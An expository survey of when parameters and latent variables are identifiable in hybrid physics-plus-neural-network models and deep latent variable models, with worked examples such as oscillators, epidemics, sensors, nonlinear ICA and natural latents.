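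Takeishi (2026) writes in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* that the physical parameters may become unidentifiable "regardless of their original identifiability". Takeishi and Kalousis (2023) prove a general version in *Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models*. If the network can approximate any continuous function, any change in the physical parameters can be offset by new weights that bring the training error arbitrarily close to its old value. Real networks are finite, but Takeishi and Kalousis expect the result to hold approximately whenever the network is much more flexible than the formula. The value of θ that a program reports then depends on the penalty it uses to restrain the network.

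What a network can absorb depends on its inputs. If the engineer's network receives only the temperature T, so that y = kx + g(T), and she varies stretch and temperature independently, the network cannot imitate a change in kx, so k is identifiable. If she made all her long stretches on hot days, the network could absorb k again.

The order of the parts also matters. If the physical formula's output goes into the network, the final prediction may not depend on it. This can't happen when the network's output goes into the formula, and Takeishi and Kalousis regard such models as generally less problematic. But their internal quantities can still be wrong. Suppose a network estimates the stretch from a photograph and the formula multiplies that estimate by k. Doubling k and halving the network's output leaves the predicted force unchanged.

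### A network inside the differential equation

Many hybrids put the network inside an equation for a rate of change, so the question is whether the data determine a whole function. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* extends the usual definition to this case. An unknown function is globally structurally identifiable if every choice of the unknown functions and parameters that gives the same measured outputs contains that same function. The definition applies to the function, not the weights. Loman and Baker (2025) point out in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* that testing the weights is uninformative because different weights can produce exactly the same function.

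Consider a damped oscillator with position X and velocity V, in which a network f supplies an unknown part of the restoring force:

X' = V

V' = f(X) − kX − cV

The network can absorb the stiffness k, just as it did in the stretching experiment. If the truth is k = 4 and f = −X³, then k = 1 and f = −3X − X³ give the same motion from every starting point. The network can't absorb the damping c, because it receives only the position. When the oscillator passes through the same position at speeds of 1 and 2 in the same direction, its accelerations differ by exactly c, whatever f(X) is. So the parameter called "damping" does measure damping, but the one called "stiffness" can take any value. If the developer also gives the network the velocity, c becomes arbitrary too.

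Loman and Baker show the same absorption in a model of a protein that stimulates its own production, X' = f(X) − dX. Any other decay rate d* gives the same equation if the production function becomes f(X) + (d* − d)X. They simulated data with an S-shaped production curve and fitted the model in three ways: with the curve known, with only its formula known, and with a network in its place. All three fitted the data equally well. The first two determined d, but the version with the network could fit the data with a broad range of values for d.

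Some general knowledge about the curve helps determine d. If production must level off at high concentrations, the function cannot contain an extra straight line, and d is unique. If the modeller knows only that production never falls as X rises, the fitted d can be too high but not too low. However, both arguments rely on the curve's behaviour at very large X, where a real data set may have no measurements.

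In some hybrids the physical terms contribute nothing. Suppose a model of microbes X feeding on a nutrient S is

X' = f(X, S) − dX − cX²

S' = −g(X, S) − λS

with networks for f and g. Even if the laboratory measures both X and S perfectly, the data determine only the two right-hand sides as wholes. Fitting this model is equivalent to fitting a neural ordinary differential equation, in which networks supply every rate of change and there is no theory at all. A developer could still report d as the "death rate".

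#### How the rest of the model can help

A restriction on the networks can make the parameters identifiable again. Take a predator-prey model with prey X₁ and predators X₂:

X₁' = αX₁ + f(X₁, X₂)

X₂' = δX₂ + g(X₁, X₂)

The predator-prey model resembles the microbe model, but its networks describe encounters between the species, so the modeller requires both networks to be zero when either species is absent. This constraint keeps the networks from absorbing α, the prey's growth rate without predators. If ecologists count both species, everything in the model is identifiable.

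If researchers count only the prey, α is still identifiable but the predator numbers are not. Replacing X₂ with λX₂^ρ, for any positive λ and ρ, fits the data equally well. An estimated rise from 10 predators to 20 could therefore be a real rise from 100 to 400, so the variable supports a tracking claim but not a scaled one. Assuming that g is a constant multiple of f fixes ρ and leaves only the scale λ unknown.

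The choice of measurement can matter more than the choice of network. In another example from the same paper, two substances stimulate each other:

X₁' = f(X₂) − cX₁

X₂' = X₁ − dX₂

Measuring X₂, the network's own input, determines only c + d and the combination f(X₂) − cdX₂. If the true values are c = 0.8 and d = 0.3, a model with c = d = 0.55 fits equally well once the network adds 0.0625X₂ to its output, but its estimate of X₁ is 83 per cent too high whenever X₂ is steady. Measuring X₁ instead determines c, d and f, provided that f is not a straight line and has no flat stretches. In the paper's simulations, the fits to either substance were good, but only the fits to X₁ also predicted the other substance correctly. Measuring X₂ would have been enough to determine c, d and f if the starting values of both substances had been known.

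A network can be unidentifiable even when it is the only unknown. One example is the model X₁' = f(X₂) − X₁, X₂' = (X₁ − 1)X₂, where f is the network and only X₁ is measured. Doubling X₂ throughout leaves the second equation true, and halving the network's input leaves the first one true as well, so X₁ stays the same.

Two unknown functions can also compensate for each other. Loman, Salmaniw and colleagues (2026), in *Learning functional components of PDEs from data using neural networks*, study a population that spreads out at random while its members attract or repel one another and drift across a landscape. One unknown function, W, describes the interaction at each distance, and another, V, describes the landscape. Once the population has settled into a steady pattern with density u, each spatial frequency j in the pattern gives one equation,

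L(j) + W(j)u(j) + V(j) = 0

where L is the logarithm of the density. If V is known, one pattern gives W at every frequency that the pattern contains. If both are unknown, there is one equation for two unknowns, and clustering could be due to attraction or to a good spot in the landscape. A second, different steady pattern of the same population gives a second equation and fixes both functions, at every frequency where the two patterns differ.

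### A network that supplies a changing parameter

Transmission rates change during an epidemic because people change their behaviour. A modeller can let a network with time as its input supply the rate β(t):

S' = −β(t)SI

I' = β(t)SI − γI

Here S is the number of susceptible people, I the number infected and γ the recovery rate. We can't treat β(t) as a state that never changes, as we would a constant parameter, because its rate of change is also unknown. Martinelli (2022), in *Identifiability of nonlinear ODE Models with Time-Varying Parameters*, notes that such a parameter plays the same role as an unknown input, like an unmeasured push on the spring, and develops a procedure for testing whether it can be identified. For a widely used HIV model, the procedure's results contradict earlier published ones, which suggests that informal checks are easy to get wrong.

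In the epidemic model the problem is visible by hand. Suppose a health agency records only I and knows how many people were susceptible at the start. Choose a value for γ. Adding the two equations gives S' = −I' − γI, so S follows from the record, and then

β(t) = (I'/I + γ)/S

If γ changes, β(t) can change to compensate and leave the infected curve exactly the same, as long as S and β stay positive. One outbreak therefore cannot determine either quantity if the network can represent any function β(t). A second outbreak with the same γ and β(t) but different starting numbers gives a second formula for β(t), and in general the two formulas agree only at the correct γ.

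The simulations in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto, 2026) fit this argument. The model included a very small neural network and had eight fitted parameters in total. With 60 measurements of one outbreak, the widest relative confidence interval was 1,757 per cent. Extending the record to 80 measurements reduced it to 474 per cent, while splitting 80 measurements between two outbreaks reduced it to 17 per cent.

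A larger hybrid model, trained in the conventional way on the two-outbreak data, had an error of at most 1.10 per cent on the infected curves. Its error on β(t) was 20.35 per cent, against 0.16 per cent for the small model. An agency that judged the larger model by its fit would have trusted a badly wrong transmission rate. The conventional procedure also included a network of the small size, which did not recover β(t) as accurately, so the difference must come partly from the training and selection methods.

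### A network between the state and the sensor

Sometimes theory supplies the whole differential equation, but nobody knows how the instrument responds. Biologists follow a protein through a fluorescent marker, health agencies follow an epidemic through wastewater, and ecologists estimate animal numbers from droppings. Loman and colleagues write such models as

X' = F(X; p), Y = h(X)

where p stands for the unknown parameters and h is an unknown function called the observation map. They assume that h always rises or always falls, so that each reading corresponds to one state. A network can stand in for h during fitting.

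#### Decay without production

Suppose a substance simply decays, so X' = −dX. Neither d nor h is identifiable. If a decay rate d₁ and a map h₁ fit the readings, so does any other rate d₂ with the map

h₂(x) = h₁((x/k)^(d₁/d₂))

for any positive k. Taking d₁ = 1 per hour, h₁(x) = x², d₂ = 2 and k = 1 gives h₂(x) = x. The two models then give the same readings:

| Time (hours) | Reading Y | Amount X if d = 1 and Y = X² | Amount X if d = 2 and Y = X |
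|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 13.5 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.35 | 1.83 |

The substance has a half-life of 42 minutes in one model and 21 minutes in the other. Knowing that the experiment started with 10 units would not determine which half-life is right, because a model with d = 2 and Y = 10X also gives the same readings, starting at 100. A second known amount would, because the sensor would read 25 for 5 units if Y = X² but 50 if Y = 10X.

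#### Decay with production

Now let the substance also enter at a constant rate p, so that X' = p − dX. If p is known to be 1, both d and h become identifiable.

The amount now settles at 1/d, and its distance from that level shrinks in proportion to e^(−dt). Over a small enough range, any smooth curve with a non-zero slope is nearly straight, so close to the steady level the reading's distance from its own final value shrinks at the same rate. As Loman and colleagues explain, the unknown map rescales the state axis but not the time axis, so d can still be determined from the readings.

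The same reasoning doesn't work for pure decay, where X approaches zero, the edge of its allowed range. The map need not resemble a sloped line there. Y = X², for example, is flat at zero. If the modeller knew that the sensor responds in proportion to small amounts, she could get d from the last part of the decay curve.

Once d is known, the times of the readings can also be used to calibrate the sensor. If d is 0.5 per hour, the steady level is 2, and a container that starts empty holds 1 unit after 1.39 hours. The reading then is h(1), and readings at other times give other points on the curve. Loman and colleagues prove that ideal data determine the whole map even when the starting amounts are unknown.

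If p is unknown, d is still identifiable, but the scale of the amounts is not. Tripling p triples every amount, and replacing h(x) with h(x/3) then leaves the readings unchanged.

| Production rate | Decay rate d | Map h | Strongest claim for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Not identifiable | Known only up to a power and a scale | Tracking |
| Known to be 1 | Identifiable | Identifiable | In units |
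| Unknown | Identifiable | Known only up to scale | Scaled |

Loman and colleagues also give general conditions for identifiability in models with one state. Neither the parameters nor the map can be identified if X has no steady level within its range and no solution leaves that range in a finite time when followed backwards. Both can be identified if four conditions hold: the modeller knows whether h rises or falls, the state moves towards or away from each steady level exponentially, the number of steady levels and these exponential rates determine all the parameters, and some solution leaves the range in a finite time when followed backwards. With known production, a nearly empty container meets the last condition because it was completely empty a short time earlier.

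#### Chains, epidemics and predators

Models with several states can have more information in their timing. Suppose a radioactive substance N₁ decays at rate λ₁ into a second substance N₂, which decays at rate λ₂, and a faulty detector responds to N₂ in an unknown way. Eliminating N₁ gives the sum and product of the rates but not which is which, the same ambiguity as in the tissue-sampling drug model. Here there is a way out. Since

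N₂' = λ₁N₁ − λ₂N₂

and N₁ is positive, N₂ can never fall faster than λ₂N₂. The fastest fall at a given reading, over many runs, therefore reveals λ₂. Both rates are identifiable even though the detector's response is known only up to scale, and one sample containing a known amount of N₂ fixes the scale as well.

For an epidemic with a constant transmission rate β, seen through wastewater, the recovery rate γ is identifiable, but β and the map are known only up to scale. Doubling every population and halving β gives the same course of infection. Knowing the total population removes this freedom. Loman and colleagues checked the result by fitting a small network to 51 noise-free readings from a simulated town of 1,000 people, with β = 8 × 10⁻⁴ and γ = 0.2. They kept the 20 best fits in each case:

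| Total population | Fitted γ | Fitted β (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.1998 to 0.2000 | 7.994 to 8.000 |
| Unknown | 0.1998 to 0.2001 | 1.97 to 15.6 |

With the population unknown, β varied almost eightfold across excellent fits, while γ hardly changed. The effective reproduction number, here βS/γ, does not change when the populations are rescaled, so the agency can still learn whether the epidemic is growing.

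In a predator-prey model where ecologists observe the predators only through an unknown map, the prey's growth rate and the predators' death rate are identifiable. The attack rate, or how quickly each predator removes prey, is not, because twice as many predators that are half as effective would eat the same number of prey. Loman and colleagues prove that the attack rate remains unidentifiable even if the ecologists count the prey directly and add any number of uncalibrated predator sensors. A single count of the actual predators would determine the scale of the predator population, and with it the attack rate.

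A hybrid model can thus contain a trustworthy death rate and an arbitrary attack rate, and the quality of the fit doesn't show which is which. It makes little sense to call such a model interpretable as a whole. The developer has to justify the physical name of each quantity separately.

#### Sensors with their own dynamics

A fluorescent marker takes time to build up and fade, so its level doesn't directly show the current state X. Loman and colleagues model the marker's level R as R' = f(X) − dR, where f is an unknown production rate and d is the marker's decay rate. If production is never negative and the marker can start at any level, d is identifiable, and the rest of the problem reduces to an ordinary unknown map. For a protein that only decays, biologists can therefore learn the marker's decay rate but not the protein's.

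In contrast, every parameter is identifiable in the Goodwin model, a genetic oscillator with three components, even when only the marker is measured. This result depends on how the equations are written. Production of the first component is a/(1 + X₃^m), and the 1 in the denominator means that production is half its maximum when X₃ = 1, so X₃ is expressed in units of the amount that halves production. Replacing the 1 with an unknown constant would make the scale of X₃ arbitrary again, so converting X₃ into molecules per cell still requires a measurement. Likewise, the production rate of 1 in the earlier example is an anchor if somebody has measured it, but not if the modeller chose it to keep the equation tidy.

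### How much identifiability a network costs in practice

These proofs assume unlimited perfect data. Loman and Baker used simulated noisy data to measure what a modeller loses by replacing a known formula with a network, and found that the loss varies greatly from model to model.

In a small gene circuit with two unknown functions, the decay rate stayed well determined whether networks represented neither function, one or both. In an epidemic model with an unusual infection process, the network version estimated the recovery rate almost as precisely as a version with the correct formula. The textbook formula also matched the infected curve, but it gave a narrow interval around a wrong recovery rate and predicted too large an outbreak. In an insect model, however, replacing the formula for larval deaths with a network made both the estimated egg-laying rate and the predicted number of eggs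 much worse.

Constraining the network with simple facts about the unknown function can recover much of the lost accuracy. In a chain of four substances, each suppressing production of the next, Loman and Baker measured only the last. An unrestricted network predicted the other three badly. A network whose output had to decrease as its input rose, and stay between the function's true limits, did almost as well as a model with the exact function. However, a modeller would rarely know those limits.

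Loman and Baker test whether data determine a learned function by fitting the model 100 to 200 times from random starting weights and plotting the resulting functions together. If equally good fits give different functions, the data don't determine the function. Agreement among the fits is weaker evidence that the data do determine it, because the same network and fitting program may miss the same alternatives every time.

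There is not yet software for the structural question comparable to what exists for ordinary parameters, so a modeller has to do the algebra by hand. A useful first step is to change one named parameter on paper, work out what the network would have to output to cancel the change, and check whether its inputs and restrictions permit that output. For the damped oscillator, this takes two lines and separates the stiffness from the damping before anyone trains a network.

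## Latent variables learned without known equations

In a hybrid model, the modeller writes at least some of the equations, so a parameter such as damping has a fixed place in them. Often, though, she has no equations. She may have ten thousand photographs of a water tank and want a program to find the few quantities that explain them. The usual tool is a *deep latent variable model*, which represents an observation x as the output of a neural network, the *decoder*, applied to a few random latent variables z. A second network, the *encoder*, estimates z from x. After training, the modeller changes one latent at a time, looks at the decoded pictures, and names the latent after what she sees, such as "position", "energy" or "water level".

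Factor analysts have the same habit. The statistician Brian Everitt objected in a 1984 passage, reprinted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), that latent variables "will never be anything more than is contained in the observed variables". When a modeller has only photographs, it is easy to prove that the data do not even determine the latents.

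### Rotating the latents

Suppose the photographs differ in only two ways, the water level z1 and the brightness of the lamp z2. The two are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean zero and variance one. A decoder f turns (z1, z2) into a photograph. Now define two new latents by rotating the old ones through 45 degrees:

z1' = (z1 + z2)/√2, z2' = (z2 − z1)/√2

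The proof has three steps:

1. The joint density of z1 and z2 is proportional to exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation preserves that distance, so z1' and z2' are also independent standard Gaussians.
2. Build a new decoder f' that first undoes the rotation and then applies f.
3. Then f'(z1', z2') = f(z1, z2), so the new model produces the same photographs with the same probabilities.

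The two models are observationally equivalent, so more photographs won't distinguish them. If the modeller gets the second model and names z1' "water level", her variable will have a correlation of 0.71 with the true level and the same correlation with the brightness. Turning up the lamp raises z1' while the water stays still, so even a tracking claim fails. Rotating the latents by any other angle also gives an equivalent model, and a 90-degree rotation swaps the two quantities. The angle can even vary with the distance from the origin, which twists the latents.

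Training the same model twice shows the freedom in practice. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) did this with data on gene activity in cells. Each run produced much the same clusters of cells, but their positions relative to one another changed.

### Why independence is not enough

The rotation above relies on the latents being Gaussian. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that linear factor models are identifiable when the latents are non-Gaussian. For example, two independent latents that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives a diamond, where an extreme value of one latent forces the other close to zero, so the rotated pair is no longer independent. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses this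 to separate linearly mixed signals, by searching for the combination of the recordings that makes the outputs independent.

A nonlinear decoder removes this protection. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can take any form, and they published the full results in 1999. For any two variables x1 and x2, they construct a function g(x1, x2) that is independent of x1. One way to do it is to use the conditional percentile,

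g(x1, x2) = P(X2 ≤ x2 given X1 = x1)

Let x1 be a person's height and x2 their weight. Then g is the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height, g is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, so it is independent of height. Height and g together determine weight, so a decoder can reconstruct the data from them. An analyst could therefore report either height and "weight for height" or weight and "height for weight" as the two independent components.

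Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, call this consequence absurd because it allows any observed variable to be treated as an independent component. They add that the shapes of the distributions cannot identify the true components, because transforming each component separately can give it any distribution.

In 2019 Locatello and colleagues extended the result to *disentanglement*, the attempt to make each latent correspond to one factor in the data. They proved that for any two or more independent continuous latents, there are infinitely many other sets with exactly the same distribution in which every new latent depends on every old one. One can construct such a set by converting each latent to a standard Gaussian through its percentiles, applying the rotation, and converting back. If the latents are uniform between 0 and 1, the pair (0.9, 0.5)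 becomes (1.28, 0) on the Gaussian scale, (0.91, −0.91) after the 45-degree rotation, and (0.82, 0.18) after converting back. The new latents are still uniform and independent, but each one mixes the two original latents.

### What restores identifiability

These constructions work because the scrambled latents satisfy every assumption that the true ones do. To rule out the scrambled latents, the modeller needs additional observations or assumptions that distinguish them from the true ones.

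One option is to use a second observed variable u, called an *auxiliary variable*, that shifts the distribution of the latents. Suppose the modeller knows the month of each photograph and assumes that level and brightness are independent within each month. In August, heavy use of the tank raises the variance of the level to 4, while the variance of the brightness stays at 1. The rotated latents then have variances of 2.5 each and a correlation of −0.6 in August, so they violate the independence assumption, which the true latents satisfy. But the rotated pair would still be independent if August quadrupled both variances or changed only the averages, so the auxiliary variable has to affect the latents in sufficiently different ways.

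The order of the photographs can also distinguish the true latents from the rotated pair. Suppose the level has a correlation of 0.9 with its value the day before, and the brightness only 0.1. For the true latents, today's level does not help to predict tomorrow's brightness. For the rotated pair, z1' today and z2' tomorrow have a correlation of −0.4, which is half the difference between 0.1 and 0.9. If the level and the brightness had the same day-to-day correlation, that difference would be zero, and the order would not help to distinguish the pairs if the latents were Gaussian.

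An intervention changes one quantity and leaves the mechanism behind the other alone. Pumping water into the tank changes the distribution of only one true latent, but it changes the distributions of both rotated ones. *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science* (Yao, Muller and Locatello, 2024) summarises the proofs. With one intervention on each latent, the modeller still has to assume a particular form for the decoder or for the causal relations among the latents, but she can drop those assumptions if she has a pair of interventions on each.

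Sparse changes need nobody to intervene. In two photographs taken a second apart, the lamp may have flickered while the level stayed put. One true latent differs between the photographs, but both rotated latents do. The modeller can therefore prefer the model in which the fewest latents change from one photograph to the next, as long as level and brightness don't always change together. (Labelling some photographs with the true level is another remedy, and models built from named concepts depend on it.)

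### The theorem for auxiliary variables

Khemakhem and colleagues proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 2020, and Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, adapted it to models that contain some physics. Suppose there are d latents, independent once u is known, and that each has a density of the form

p(z_i | u) ∝ Q_i(z_i) exp(T_i1(z_i)λ_i1(u) + … + T_ie(z_i)λ_ie(u))

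The functions T are the same for every u, and only the numbers λ change with it. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both depend on u, e is 2 and the two functions are z and z². The theorem needs four conditions:

1. The decoder never gives the same noise-free output for two different settings of the latents.
2. The measurement noise does not erase information. (Technically, its characteristic function is zero almost nowhere.)
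3. The functions T are differentiable almost everywhere and linearly independent.
4. There are de + 1 values of u, written u₀ to u_de, for which the de vectors λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(u_de) − λ(u₀) are linearly independent.

The last is the variability condition, the exact version of the demand that u affect the latents in different ways. Two Gaussian latents need at least five months. If all four conditions hold, then any two models of this form that fit the data equally well are related by

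T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c

where the tildes mark the second model, A is a constant invertible matrix and c is a constant vector.

The proof works by subtraction. Leaving out the noise, the log-density of a photograph x in month u is the log-density of its latents plus a term for how much the decoder stretches space at that point. That term is the same in every month, so it cancels when we subtract month u₀ from month u:

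log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = Σ T_ij(z_i)[λ_ij(u) − λ_ij(u₀)] + constant

The data determine the left-hand side. Each additional month gives another linear equation in the de unknown values of T, and de independent equations determine those values up to A and c.

How much freedom A leaves depends on what u changes:

| What the modeller can assume | What remains free |
|---|---|
| Independent latents, no auxiliary variable | Nearly everything, including nonlinear mixtures |
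| Gaussian latents, u shifts only the means | Linear mixtures of the latents |
| Gaussian latents, u changes means and variances | Order, sign, scale and zero point |
| Latents of no particular form, u varied enough | Order, and a separate one-to-one rescaling of each latent |

In the best of these cases, the modeller gets a list of latents in arbitrary order. The latent for water level could be second in the list, and its value could fall as the water rises. Once she has matched it to the water level and checked its direction, the third row of the table supports a scaled claim and the fourth a tracking claim, but neither claim gives the level in centimetres.

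The result also depends on the real quantities being independent within each month, which the photographs cannot confirm. If the caretaker turns up the lamp whenever the tank is low, the true level and brightness are not independent, and a model that enforces independence will return some other pair.

### Hybrid models with latents of their own

The hybrid models in the previous section contained one set of physical parameters for the whole data set. A *hybrid deep generative model* describes many systems at once, such as a thousand different pendulums, and its encoder estimates the parameters of each from a recording. Ye and colleagues examined whether such models are identifiable. Their main example is a pendulum with friction and an external push:

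φ'' + ω² sin φ + ξφ' − A cos(2πνt) = 0

Here φ is the angle, ω sets the natural frequency, ξ is the damping, and A and ν are the strength and frequency of the driving force. The modeller knows only the first two terms of the equation. A network models the remaining terms, using three separate latent variables that should represent ξ, A and ν.

Existing models of this type give the network's latents an *unconditional prior*, the same standard Gaussian distribution for every recording, so the rotation argument applies to them directly. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues replace the observed variable u with other recordings of the same pendulum. The program reads several recordings of the pendulum released from different angles, computes a distribution for the latents from them, and then predicts a further recording. Ye and colleagues call this meta-learning because the program trains on many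 small tasks, one per pendulum, and learns how to adapt to a new pendulum.

They compared this model with two earlier ones, APHYNITY and a physics-integrated variational autoencoder (hybrid VAE), which both use a penalty to restrain the network. The table gives the correlation between the network's latents and the true parameters, the mean squared error in reconstructing the recording the encoder had seen, and the error in predicting a new recording.

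| System | Model | Correlation | Seen recording | New recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pendulum | APHYNITY | 0.79 | 0.052 | 2.37 |
| | Hybrid VAE | 0.59 | 0.027 | 1.74 |
| | Meta-learning | 0.99 | 0.029 | 0.069 |
| Simulated double pendulum | APHYNITY | 0.50 | 0.049 | 12.9 |
| | Hybrid VAE | 0.51 | 0.041 | 5.52 |
| | Meta-learning | 0.98 | 0.038 | 0.28 |
| Filmed double pendulum | APHYNITY | Unknown | 0.038 | 5.16 |
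| | Hybrid VAE | Unknown | 0.0022 | 1.87 |
| | Meta-learning | Unknown | 0.027 | 0.029 |

Reconstruction accuracy would have been a misleading way to choose among these models. On the filmed pendulum, the hybrid VAE reconstructed the data it was given about twelve times more accurately than the meta-learning model, but did about 65 times worse on new recordings. In a simulated heat-flow system, the older models already reached correlations of 0.98 and 0.94, probably because the missing physics had little effect there.

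The experiment also supported the variability condition. With three Gaussian latents, the theorem requires 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 different pendulums. The correlation passed 0.85 at seven and levelled off from eight onward.

Even with a correlation of 0.99, the first latent could still be a blend of damping and push, and so could the second, because the measure, like the theorem, allows for a linear transformation of the latents. The theorem does not cover ω. Ye and colleagues argue that the fixed formula protects ω from the rotation problem, and their model estimated it best, with a typical error of 0.13 on a range from 0.8 to 3.1, compared with 0.20 and 0.26 for the others. But the network also receives the angle, so it can absorb a shift in ω² common to all the pendulums, just as the network in the damped oscillator absorbed the stiffness. Only the prior on ω, which the modeller chooses, works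 against such a shift.

The gain was smaller in a harder problem. *HAPI-EP* (Vadhavkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to simulated hearts, using a known equation for how each patch of tissue fires and a network for how the signal spreads. The correlation for the network's latents was 0.71, compared with 0.34 for the hybrid VAE.

### Parameters of unknown dynamical systems

Yao and colleagues treat the parameters of a dynamical system as latent variables and its trajectory as the observation. If the modeller knows the form of the equations and the parameters are structurally identifiable, fitting the trajectory by least squares recovers them. Tests on 63 benchmark systems and a pole balanced on a cart all gave accurate estimates. If the modeller doesn't know the form, Locatello's theorem applies and the parameters are in general not identifiable.

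Pairs of trajectories can partly identify the parameters of an unknown system. Yao and colleagues train an encoder on pairs from the same system that share some parameters but not others. They train a reserved block of latents to match across each pair, and all the latents together to be sufficient to reconstruct both trajectories. They prove that the reserved block then encodes all the shared parameters and nothing else, though the parameters can be mixed within it by any invertible map.

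One study paired wind simulation runs that shared a setting called layer thickness and divided the model's twelve latents into three blocks of four, with one block reserved for the thickness. A classifier could read the thickness from that block with nearly perfect accuracy but did poorly with the other two. It scored about 60 per cent on every block of two comparison models, which lacked either the pairing or a differential equation solver.

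For real sea-surface temperatures, there was no true parameter to compare with. Yao and colleagues paired nearby places on the same latitude and called the shared block "latitude-related". A classifier using this block identified the climate zone (tropical, temperate or polar) with 90 per cent accuracy, against 47 and 70 per cent for the comparison models. This is good evidence that the block contains information about latitude, but it doesn't show that the block contains only that. Places within a few degrees of each other also share an ocean basin and its currents, and training would put information about those in the block too. The name comes from the rule for choosing pairs, so it can't be more specific than that rule.

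### Equations that hold up to a change of coordinates

Some programs learn the latents and an equation for them together. The hope is that latents that follow a short equation are probably the system's natural variables. *Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents FLARE, which does this for systems under an external force. It compresses a high-dimensional recording into a few latents and describes their motion with a few terms selected from a list of candidates.

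To test it, they hid three known systems behind 64 channels of nonlinear measurements. For a damped pendulum, FLARE returned the correct equation with nearly correct coefficients. For an oscillator with two states and a rotating body with three, the equations did not match term by term. Zhu and colleagues therefore allowed an *affine* change of coordinates,

s = Az + b

where s lists the physical variables, z the latents, A is an invertible matrix and b a constant vector. After this conversion (and a rescaling of the forces for the rotating body), the equations approximately agreed with the true ones. They describe the need for it as a consequence of latent representations not being unique, and not as a failure to recover the dynamics.

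They are right about the dynamics, but a reader who looks at the raw equation can still go badly wrong. Take a population that grows according to s' = s − s², and suppose the program finds the latent z with s = 2z + 1. Substituting gives

z' = −z − 2z²

The two equations describe the same motion, but the linear term is positive in the first and negative in the second. Someone who calls z "population" would therefore report that the population is decaying when it is growing.

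The score is also fairly generous, because A and b contain twelve adjustable numbers when there are three states. Finding those numbers requires records of the true physical variables, which FLARE's users will rarely have. Zhu and colleagues did not have them for their larger tests on a heated plate, a robot arm and a building frame in an earthquake. They judged those tests by prediction error, and the medians were 4.4, 1.4 and 9.9 per cent respectively. That accuracy is useful over 500 steps, but all the affine versions of an equation predict equally well, so it gives no reason to call a latent variable "displacement".

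### Distances can be identifiable when latents are not

Syrota and colleagues propose identifying the relations between latents rather than the latents themselves. Suppose two models represent the same three photographs of the tank, with water at 10, 40 and 90 centimetres. The first assigns them the latent values 1, 2 and 3, and its decoder computes the level as 10z². The second assigns them 1, 4 and 9, and its decoder computes the level as 10z. The middle photograph's latent value is exactly halfway between the other two in the first model, but closer to that of the 10-centimetre photograph in the second.

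The two models agree if we measure distance after decoding. To do this, we move the latent gradually from one value to the next and add up how far the decoded level travels. Both models give 30 centimetres for the first gap and 50 for the second. With several latents, many routes connect two points, and the distance is the length of the shortest one, called the *geodesic* distance. Syrota and colleagues prove that this distance is the same in all equivalent models, as are angles and volumes measured in this way. The proof assumes that the decoders are smooth, that none of them maps two latent points to the same output, and that they all trace out the same surface in the space of possible data.

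They checked this by training 30 models from different random starts and measuring the distances between the same 100 pairs of images in each. Geodesic distances varied less from model to model than straight-line distances between latents, for both handwritten digits and photographs of faces. The decoder for the faces did not guarantee unique outputs, so the method seems to tolerate some violation of that assumption.

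The user still has to choose how to measure distance between observations, and the choice can reverse a conclusion. If the tank's gauge recorded the logarithm of the level, the first gap (a factor of 4) would be larger than the second (a factor of 2.25). Distances also don't provide axes. A biologist could use them to argue that two types of cell resemble each other more than either resembles a third, but not to determine which direction in the latent space to call "age".

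### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one model's latent must be a function of another's. They have in mind translation between the concepts of people and AI systems, and also between old and new scientific theories. Two modellers, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the same two observables X1 and X2, and the theorem makes two assumptions about them:

- *Agreement*: both models give the same probabilities for X1 and X2.
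- *Mediation*: in each model, X1 and X2 are independent once the latent is known, so the latent explains everything that connects them.

Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers also has a third property, *redundancy*. A latent is redundant if X1 and X2 each determine its value, so that either one alone is enough to work it out. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both mediation and redundancy a *natural latent*.

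Redundancy is sufficient because it ensures that Bob's latent determines Alice's. Given the value of Bob's latent, X1 and X2 are independent, but each still determines Alice's latent, so the two must always give the same value. Independent variables can always agree only if there is just one possible value. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, since X1 trivially explains its own connection with X2. Alice's latent must then be a function of X1 and, by the same reasoning, of X2.

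Their standard example is a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer in either half of the container gives the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one half don't help predict those of the other. Real cases usually satisfy the conditions only approximately. If someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then 1,000 times more, the two batches nearly always have the same majority result. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, nearly all from coins that are close to fair. The theorem allows small errors of this kind in mediation and redundancy, but its error bounds don't cover disagreement between the two models' predictions, and two separately trained networks never agree exactly.

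Natural latents can solve part of the tank problem. Suppose two cameras photograph the tank from opposite sides, each with its own lamp. Either photograph alone shows the water level, and they have nothing else in common, so the level is a natural latent. Any model that reproduces the pairs of photographs and explains the connection between them must therefore contain the level in some form. This doesn't require Gaussian latents or a record of the month.

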